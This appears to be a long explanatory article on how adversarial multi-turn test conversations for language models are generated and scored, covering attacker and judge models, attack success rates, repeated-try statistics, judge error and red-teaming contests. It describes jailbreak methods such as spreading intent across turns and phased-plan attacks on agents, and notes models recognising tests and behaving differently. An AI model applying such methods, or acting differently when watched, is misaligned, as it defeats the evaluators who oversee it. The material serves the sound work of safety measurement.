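# Automatically generated adversarial conversations: how they are made and how well they represent real misuse

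## What adversarial test conversations are and what they are meant to predict

An adversarial conversation is a multi-turn dialogue in which the user's side tries to draw out behaviour that a language model's developer wants to prevent. Developers run these conversations before releasing a model, and government institutes and specialist testing firms also run them. People write some by hand, and other language models write many of the rest from short instructions, sometimes thousands at a time. Developers include the results in the safety reports they publish with new models, and readers naturally take them as a forecast of how the model will behave once the public has it. How well generated conversations support such a forecast depends a good deal on what the reader wants to predict.

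### A refund the policy forbids

Suppose an online shoe shop has a customer-service bot. Shop policy forbids refunds after 30 days, and the owner wants to know whether a persistent customer could get one anyway. A tester sets up a simulated customer who bought a pair 45 days ago and asks for a refund. The bot refuses and quotes the policy. The customer explains that the shoes were a gift, and the bot apologises but refuses again. The customer then complains about the fit, quotes the bot's apology and asks for an exception. By the sixth message, the bot offers the refund.

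The bot is the target model, the model under test. The attacker writes the customer's messages, and is called the attacker model if it is a language model. A turn is one message and its reply, so this conversation has six turns. Afterwards, a judge reads the transcript and decides whether the bot failed. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. The decision is easy here, but it would be harder if the bot had offered a voucher for the full price. The tester has to decide in advance whether that counts as a failure.

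Suppose the attacker now tries five different refund situations ten times each, and the judge records a failure in 6 of the 50 conversations. The attacker's success rate is 12%, and the shop wants that number to be low. If all six failures came from two of the five situations, the success rate counted by goal is two out of five, or 40%. Both figures can be called the "attack success rate".

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case as an objective $o$, the user's messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the target's replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a rubric $r(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})$ that equals 1 if the unwanted behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. The success rate by attempt is the average of $r$ over all test cases. The rubric scores the whole conversation, so a bot that promises a refund at turn four and withdraws it at turn six may still fail.

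### Why single prompts are not enough

Much safety testing sends a model a single message and judges its reply. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but some failures can occur only after earlier exchanges. Huang and colleagues, for instance, test whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user wrongly insists that it is mistaken, which requires the model to have already answered. A tester could paste an invented history into a single prompt, but then the earlier replies would not be the target model's own.

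A user can also spread a request over several messages so that no single message reveals the intent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks as distributing intent in this way. The shoe customer might ask which vouchers the shop offers, then whether a voucher can replace a return, then for one worth exactly the price of the shoes. A judge who saw only one of these questions would find nothing to object to.

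Published results show a wide gap between single-prompt and multi-turn tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, the model responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of multi-turn conversations on the same subject. For child safety, the figures were 99.90% and 84%. These results are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the multi-turn figures rose to 94% for self-harm and 100% for child safety. The whole gap cannot be attributed to the conversational format, because Anthropic grades the two kinds of test by different criteria and one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation.

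Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances, which alone can raise the success rate substantially. Cisco, which sells security products, reported that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% with multi-turn conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. If each try independently had a 2.74% chance of success, ten tries would succeed at least once about 24% of the time ($1 - 0.9726^{10} \approx 0.243$), so repetition could in principle explain the entire increase for GPT-5.4.

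Repetition does not easily explain a change in the ranking. If tries were independent, the model with the lower rate on one prompt would also have the lower rate over ten. Yet *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the report behind Cisco's figures, found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same models differently. The study covered 15 models and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. That is roughly 95 conversations per model, so models with close scores may have swapped places by chance. Still, a shop that chose its bot on single-prompt scores alone would risk picking one that ranks worse in multi-turn tests.

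### Fixed scripts and adaptive attackers

In a fixed script, all the user's messages are written before the test begins. The fourth message in the refund test might read "but you just apologised". If the bot never apologised, that message makes no sense and the rest of the script tests very little. An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a model, chooses each message $x_{t+1}$ after reading the conversation so far, $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t$. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn dialogue, makes the same distinction. It calls an evaluation interactive only if the target's reply affects what the target sees next, so a test with fixed user messages is static even if the conversation is long.

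Fixed scripts have the advantage of giving every model the same test, but they become outdated. Huang and colleagues took 73 scripted items from a benchmark that other researchers had released in February 2024. The items test whether a model takes back a correct answer. The scripts produced this failure 20.6% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 0 to 1.4% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models. Attacker models that the team trained against each of those four produced it in 18% to 52% of attempts, so the four models still had a weakness that the old scripts now rarely exposed.

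That pattern did not hold on a second task, in which the target had to respect a preference that the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. Three of the five models failed more often on the fixed items than against the trained attackers, though the team used only 20 items. The trained attackers were also narrow, tending to settle on one pattern of message that worked and keep producing it. Fifty successes from such an attacker may therefore all expose the same flaw.

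An attacker can also adapt from one conversation to the next. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave an attacker model up to 15 rounds against targets that started afresh each round. Success rose from at most 1% in the first round to between 7.9% and 16.8%. This rise combines the effect of what the attacker learned with the effect of having more tries.

Adversarial test conversations are now often partly planned and partly improvised. For the multi-turn tests in its system card, Anthropic has policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages.

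### Three uses, and what "valid" means for each

The least demanding use of these conversations is to find failures that somebody can fix. If the simulated customer gets a refund at turn six, the shop can read the transcript, change the bot's instructions and run the test again. For this purpose, a conversation is valid, even if it is not typical, as long as the judge was right about the failure and the failure could matter outside the test.

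With Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, a researcher writes a seed instruction (a short description of a scenario), an auditor model conducts the conversations, and a judge model scores them. Anthropic wrote that individual cases of worrying behaviour are informative independently of the summary scores. It also called the 111 scenarios in the pilot release too few to explore many edge cases, so a search that finds no worrying behaviour may have missed some. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, ran its automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones (questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful applications). The attacker drew out useful information on two questions, both dual-use. Anthropic can look into those two answers. The attacker failed on the other 198 questions, but a different attacker might succeed.

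A test used to rank models, or versions of one model, has to put them in the same order as real use would, but its failure rates can be far off. Suppose a shop is choosing between two bots. One fails in 12% of test conversations and the other in 20%, while in refund disputes with real customers they fail 1% and 2% of the time. The test rates are much too high, but the shop still picks the right bot because the order is the same.

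The automated behavioural audit in Anthropic's system card is one such test. An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions with each target model, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen dimensions. The absolute scores depend partly on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so it calls them "valuable primarily for comparing models". In September OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using challenging requests from real use of its products and from people it had asked to attack the model.

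Such comparisons are valid within one test but rarely across tests. *EvalSafetyGap* does not compare published success rates directly, because the studies differ in the behaviours they test, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. The survey recommends that testers report at least the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker could see hidden signals from the target's safety system, whether each trial started from a clean state, and whether one harmful reply was enough or the attacker had to complete a whole harmful task. In the refund test, changing any of these could change the 12% result even if the bot stayed the same.

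The hardest thing to get from adversarial conversations is an estimate of how often failures will occur in use. Here the mix of conversations matters as much as the target's behaviour in each of them. If real conversations fall into types, with a share $w_i$ of type $i$ and a failure rate $p_i$ within that type, the overall frequency of failure is

$$\sum_i w_i \, p_i .$$

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 customers press for a forbidden refund, that the bot grants it to 12% of them, and that nothing else goes wrong. The shop should then expect a failure in about one conversation in 4,200. The test can't measure how many customers press for a refund, and the 12% it found applies only if real customers argue roughly as the simulated one did. If most of them give up after two messages and the bot never agrees before the fifth, the true percentage is close to zero.

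For serious misuse, the shares are often unknown. The UK government's AI Security Institute says that people who commit fraud often conceal it, and that reports of AI-assisted crime do not always specify which model the criminals used. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, the institute's researchers Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build multi-turn tests around three scenarios, including romance scams. They ran about 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), and concluded that text-based models offered little practical assistance for fraud. The tests measure how much help a criminal would get from such conversations, but they cannot show how many criminals have them.

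A set of conversations can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another. Fifty variations on a single trick are what an engineer needs to stop that trick from working, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use. A random sample of customer chats would give an unbiased estimate of that rate, but with one failure in 4,200, the engineer might read for weeks before finding anything to fix.

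### What the evidence has to settle

Resemblance to real misuse matters most when the conversations are used to estimate frequency. Anthropic lists realism among the blind spots of its audit: the scenarios are not drawn from the distribution of real deployments, most sessions are in English, and very long conversations get limited coverage. A target may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In Anthropic's analysis, 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 received high scores for such awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

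Adversarial conversations that work only on the model they were built against can mislead anyone who uses them to rank models. An attacker that spent weeks learning how one shop's chatbot responds will probably make that chatbot look worse than a rival it never practised on, even if real customers would find the rival easier to persuade.

Test conversations may also cover too few situations. The refund test had five, all about shoes and in one language. A bot that passed all five might still wrongly give a refund to a customer who writes in Portuguese about a handbag.

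## What a success rate can show in theory

The 12% from the refund test accurately describes those 50 conversations. But the shop owner wants to draw a conclusion about conversations that nobody has run yet, so the figure also has to estimate something beyond those 50. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) explains what a success rate estimates and when it makes sense to compare two of them. Its framework comes from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the health of an economy.

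### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so they read both figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the trial had compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other, doctors would have learned very little from it, however many patients it enrolled. The researchers argue that published comparisons of success rates often have this flaw.

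To say what a success rate estimates, they define a threat model with three parts. A success criterion $s(R;P)$ equals 1 if the response $R$ to a harmful request $P$ is behaviour that the tester wants to rule out. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which harmful goals are of interest, and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the target and how much effort it can spend. Together with a rule for combining several tries at one goal, these fix a probability $\alpha$. If the attacker gets one try per goal and the target model replies $L(P)$, then

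$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(P);P) = 1 \,\right].$$

A tester never has direct access to the criterion $s$ or the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and uses a judge and a finite list of requests in their place. Comparing two success rates therefore has two requirements. The probabilities they estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence, in the framework's terms), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). A larger sample helps with neither, because it only reduces random error.

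A list of attack goals can include requests that don't clearly break the model's usage policy, and this can go unnoticed. In an earlier study by other researchers, attacks in the category of political activities succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 80% of the time, the highest rate of any category, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many were only questions about whether the model was able to do something. The high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

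Even if every request on a list is truly harmful, the success rates for different categories may not be comparable. The fraud requests may be harder to refuse than the weapons requests. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then describe how often the model complies in each area of actual use.

### One try or many

Some testers also give the attacker a single try at each goal, while others record a success if any of several tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues found both rules inside one published comparison, in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The established attack had one response per goal, while the new one was credited with a goal if any of its 392 responses succeeded. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$ probability of succeeding at least once in 392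 tries.

They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The new attack varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. With one try per goal, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings. With 49 tries, it rose steeply as the settings became more random, so most of the attack's apparent power came from the counting rule. They also sent the smaller model plain harmful requests, with no attack, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another team's study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks had reached 88% on that model under a similar rule, though with a different judge.

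In general, an attack that works with probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $N = 50$ this gives 92%.

The formula usually fails because it assumes that every goal is equally hard. If one goal in twenty always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 5%, but fifty tries achieve only 5% of the goals, the same as one try. Any other mixture with the same average gives a result between 5% and 92%, as long as the tries at each goal are independent, because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$. Applying the formula to an average can therefore overstate the effect of repetition but not understate it.

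Published figures show that the formula can greatly overstate the success rate over many attempts. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 in a different setting, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts almost exactly 100%.

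Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single $p$ with a spread of values across goals. They use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here $a$ and $b$. The average success rate for one try is $a/(a+b)$, and the expected share of goals that an attacker achieves within $N$ tries is

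$$1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a,\, b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 7.6$ the average is again 5%, but 50 tries achieve only about 56% of goals. From 100 tries per goal, the model predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each goal's observed rate directly gave an error of 12 points, largely because a goal with no success in 100 tries then counts as impossible.

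The spread also affects rankings. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after fifteen. The ranking of two target models can change in the same way. If one model always fails on a few goals and the other occasionally fails on many, the second can look better with one try and worse with ten. Repetition could therefore explain why Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn tests ranked models differently, even if no model has a weakness specific to conversation.

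Beta curves are also limited because they imply that every goal will eventually be achieved with enough tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution could not fit its data, in which many goals were never achieved in 100 tries and others were achieved almost every time. Its model adds a group of goals with a success probability of exactly zero, but the fit was still poor. If such goals exist, the share of goals achieved levels off below 100% as the number of tries grows. Testing cannot easily show whether they exist, because a goal with a success probability of one in a thousand also has about a 90% chance of no successes in 100 tries.

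### How long the target holds out

Reporting the whole curve avoids choosing one number of tries. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) does this with methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Its testing system, STING, targets agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. For each harmful task, a model writes a plan divided into phases, and an attacker model then talks the target through them one by one. One judge model checks each reply for refusals, and another checks whether the target has completed the phase. The attack succeeds if the target completes the last phase. Otherwise the system tries another plan, up to ten per task with ten turns each.

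Let $S$ be the number of the first plan that succeeds. The discovery curve is $\mathrm{Dis}(s) = \Pr(S \le s)$, the share of tasks on which the target has failed by plan $s$. Adding up its values gives a single score,

$$\mathrm{RMJD}(10) = \sum_{s=1}^{10} \mathrm{Dis}(s),$$

which Talokar and colleagues call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Two agents that have both failed on 60% of tasks after ten plans would have the same success rate. But if one always failed on the first plan and the other always on the tenth, their scores would be 6 and 0.6.

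The researchers tested five models on 44 tasks, each in four versions. The attack succeeded most often against Qwen3-Next, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least for these models and this attacker, changing the budget (the number of plans) did not change the order.

Survival analysis also distinguishes the chance that an attack succeeds on a given try from the chance that it has already succeeded. The hazard is the probability that plan $s$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones did not, $h(s) = \Pr(S = s \mid S \ge s)$. When goals differ in difficulty, the hazard falls with time even if the attacker and target do not change, because the easy goals drop out first. Under the beta distribution above, it falls from 5% on the first try to 0.7% by the fiftieth. The Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are similar. The first attempt succeeded 4.7%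 of the time, but between the tenth and the hundredth the average works out at about 0.65% per attempt.

Talokar and colleagues use the hazard to compare languages. Their statistical model gives each task its own baseline, so that differences in difficulty between tasks are not mistaken for differences between languages. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard for attacks in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times that for attacks in English (95% confidence interval). For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times that in English. The transcripts suggest that Qwen3-Next often went along with the task in Telugu but used its tools too badly for the result to count as a success, so the lower hazard does not show that it was more careful in that language.

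The method cannot estimate failures beyond the end of the test. If the target has not failed on a task after ten plans, the task is treated as censored, meaning that its first failure, if there is one, comes later. Since every censored task stops at the same point, the estimated curve is the cumulative share of tasks on which the target has failed.

STING's main comparison also gives it more tries than the single-prompt baseline. On a 100-point scale of how much of the harmful task an agent completed, Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 with single prompts and 72.7 with STING. The STING score is the best result from up to ten plans. With a limit of five it was still 67.8, but part of the gain over a single prompt may come from having more than one try.

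### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations take the judge's verdicts as correct. Two numbers describe how far a judge falls short: its sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly records as failures). If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected success rate on the tester's sheet is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \alpha + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

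If the true failure rate is 5% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, the observed rate is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0925$, or 9.25%. More than half of the recorded failures are false, because acceptable replies are much more common than real failures. If the developer then halves the true rate to 2.5%, the observed rate falls only to 7.1%, a reduction of 23% instead of 50%.

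A tester who knows both error rates can solve for the true one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}} .$$

Here that gives $(0.0925 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.05$, which is the correct rate. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can noticeably distort the corrected result. If the judge's false-positive rate were actually 6%, the measured rate would be 10.2%, and a tester who still assumed 5% would estimate the true rate at 6.1%.

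Repeated tries make false positives much worse. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies at random, and a goal counts as achieved if the judge flags the reply in any of 50 tries. A target that never fails would then appear to fail on 92% of goals.

A judge may also make different errors on different models, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each, but the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. The formula gives these rates if the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. They also cite a published case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

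The most direct evidence on real judges comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight judges from this literature to the same outputs. The main comparison covers 1,040 responses to single-prompt attacks, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. One of the researchers labelled all of them by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%.

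Their counts of misses and false alarms make it possible to work out the two error rates for each judge:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed success rate | Share of recorded successes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 78% |
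| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 17% |

The fifth judge got exactly the right rate only because its 16 misses happened to cancel out its 16 false alarms. A tester who checked only the total would have thought it perfect. OpenAI Moderation's total was only one point off, but more than three quarters of the successes it recorded were false.

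Two of the judges disagreed on which model was less safe. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, whereas OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The rates were similar under the human labels, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes against Llama-3, mostly requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the models was statistically significant for OpenAI Moderation but not for the HarmBench classifier.

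The judges disagree partly about what counts as harm, and better accuracy would not remove that disagreement. In an example from Wan and colleagues, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story for violence and two treated it as parody. One person produced the human labels by applying one written rule, so the error rates in the table are relative to that rule. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them plain refusals or other clear cases. They also agreed that a second attack, which alters the model itself, was far more effective. Judge error therefore matters most when a tester compares models with low and similar failure rates, as most developers do today.

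Asking the judge several times may reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the reply harmful ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so its verdicts on borderline replies had varied from one run to the next. Their test set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

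Requiring more than five agreeing verdicts, as they recommend, would not make the estimate unbiased. If a judge catches a real failure 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will catch the same failure ten times in a row only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The rule almost eliminates random false positives but misses many real failures. If the true rate were 5%, requiring ten agreeing verdicts would give an observed rate of about 1.7%. A majority vote would handle random errors better, but no amount of repetition would correct a judge that always mistakes a refusal about bombs for a success.

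### What a clean test sheet is worth

A developer with a well-trained model may run a whole test and record no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far such a result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under $H_1$ the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$, and under $H_0$ it has an acceptable one, $p_s$. If the $n$ prompts are independent, the chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$, and the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

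$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{\Pr(\text{no failures} \mid H_1)}{\Pr(\text{no failures} \mid H_0)} = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n} .$$

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to the whole list 59.4% of the time, and a safer model with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a test with no harmful responses multiplies the odds that a model has the higher rate by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 43.5%, which is little reason to release the model.

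Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the size of test that would shrink the odds to a chosen fraction $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} .$$

To cut the odds to a tenth, the developer needs 4,602 prompts at these harm rates, or 458 at rates of 1% and 0.5%. Kaur bases $\tau$ on how bad releasing an unsafe model would be compared with a needless delay. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds are even beforehand, $\tau$ should be one hundredth. That takes 9,204 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. After 520 clean results, the developer could justify a weaker claim, that the harm rate on requests like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

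Kaur also compares finding no failures in 520 prompts with finding one. If the two candidate harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, because the less safe model should fail about five times and the safer one two or three times. Finding no failures divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and finding one divides them by about 7. On a logarithmic scale, the first result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the second. Once the higher rate is below roughly 0.27%, a single failure favours it instead. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

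These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and they rarely are. Authors often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Near-duplicate conversations have the same effect. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With clusters of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio moves from 0.77 to 0.87. Kaur points out that this correction is an approximation, and here it overcorrects slightly. Modelling each cluster with a beta distribution of failure rates gives 0.83, so the evidence, already weak at 0.77, is weaker under either method.

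Even the sample size can be unclear. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur notes that readers cannot use the published figures to calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

The judge's errors also limit what a test can show. If the judge missed 44% of failures, as the HarmBench classifier did in the study of eight judges, finding no failures would have a likelihood ratio of 0.86, even with independent prompts and no false alarms. This reasoning applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble what users send. Kaur, who compared benchmarks with ordinary chats, doubts that they do.

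### What counts as evidence from an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker does not draw prompts from a fixed list, so the harm rate per prompt loses its meaning. Kaur replaces it with two probabilities that belong to the attack procedure as much as to the model. The procedure succeeds with probability $q_1$ against an unsafe model and with probability $q_0$ against an acceptable one. If it fails in $n$ independent campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

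$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n} .$$

If an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed list of prompts that gets harmful responses 0.1% of the time from unsafe models and 0.05% of the time from acceptable ones, the same evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response. If the attacker breaks 90% of both kinds of model, its failure shows nothing about whether a model is unsafe. An attacker with a high success rate is therefore a good test only if it also usually fails against acceptable models.

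Kaur says that the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates, which is only roughly true. The formula contains the ratio of the two failure rates. Compare two attackers with the same gap of ten percentage points:

- If $q_1 = 0.99$ and $q_0 = 0.89$, a failed campaign divides the odds by 11.
- If $q_1 = 0.15$ and $q_0 = 0.05$, it divides them by only 1.12.

For a successful campaign the relevant ratio is $q_1/q_0$, and the second attacker's result is now the more informative one. Its success triples the odds, while the first attacker's success multiplies them by only 1.11. When an attacker nearly always or rarely succeeds, its less common result is the more informative one.

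One of Kaur's comparisons contains an error. Kaur says that five failures by an attacker with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$ carry two orders of magnitude less evidence than one failure by an attacker with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. The paper's figures are nearly equal, at 2.92 bits for the five failures and 3.17 bits for the one, where each bit halves the odds. Per campaign, the difference is about fivefold. The main argument survives, but the penalty for a poorly discriminating attacker is smaller than the comparison implies.

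Each trial in the formula is an independent campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the last reply, has run one campaign, and treating those messages as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second independent campaign would start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

Even separate campaigns may share a weakness. Suppose an attacker's campaigns succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaigns are independent, five failures divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 59,000. But if there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model can recognise this kind of test and will behave well throughout, five failures divide the odds by only about three, and further campaigns of the same kind would not help.

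To use the formula, a tester needs values for $q_1$ and $q_0$. The tester can get $q_1$ by running the attacker against a model known to be unsafe, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample from an infected patient. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the attacker's success rate against them. Getting $q_0$ is harder because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable. Without both rates, a reader cannot tell how much of Claude Fable 5.1's near-perfect result against Gray Swan's attacker is due to the model and how much to the attacker.

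## How people, attacker models and search procedures produce the conversations

Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the target and the procedure used to produce the attack. The shoe shop could pay people to argue with its bot, have a language model play the customer, or run a program that tries hundreds of conversations and builds on the best. Each procedure has starting inputs, some feedback, and a stopping rule. These determine which failures the tester finds, how much it costs to find them, and how closely the conversations resemble what a customer would write.

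### People

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a model misbehave, named after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. The organiser recruits participants, tells them what behaviour to draw out, gives them access to the model and pays them. A participant writes a message, reads the reply and tries again until an attempt succeeds or time runs out. The organiser then decides which submissions to keep.

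How participants are paid affects what they write. Anthropic had crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs for pay) attack a language model, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some of them wrote a sentence with two blanks and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. Workers earned more if they finished more tasks in the same time, and with a template they didn't have to consider whether each attempt was any good.

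The researchers tagged about 3% of the dataset by type of harm. Discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating were the most common. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common. This mix reflects what crowdworkers produced under those incentives, so it can't substitute for the shares $w_i$ of real misuse.

Public contests pay participants for successful attacks rather than effort. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each scenario had an agent, simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and criteria for success. New scenarios opened every week. Participants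 got feedback in real time, so they could revise an attack within minutes. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, excluding staff and computing costs. The published average success rate of 12.7% is per user session, not per attempt. It overstates how well the contestants did by conversation alone because it combines direct chat attacks, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, with prompt injections, which succeeded in 27.1%.

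An automated model first judged each submission, and contestants could appeal to experts from the AI Security Institute. Contestants have good reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejects an attack but none when it wrongly accepts one, so appeals correct only wrongful rejections. The organisers did later apply a stricter judge model when selecting attacks for a permanent benchmark.

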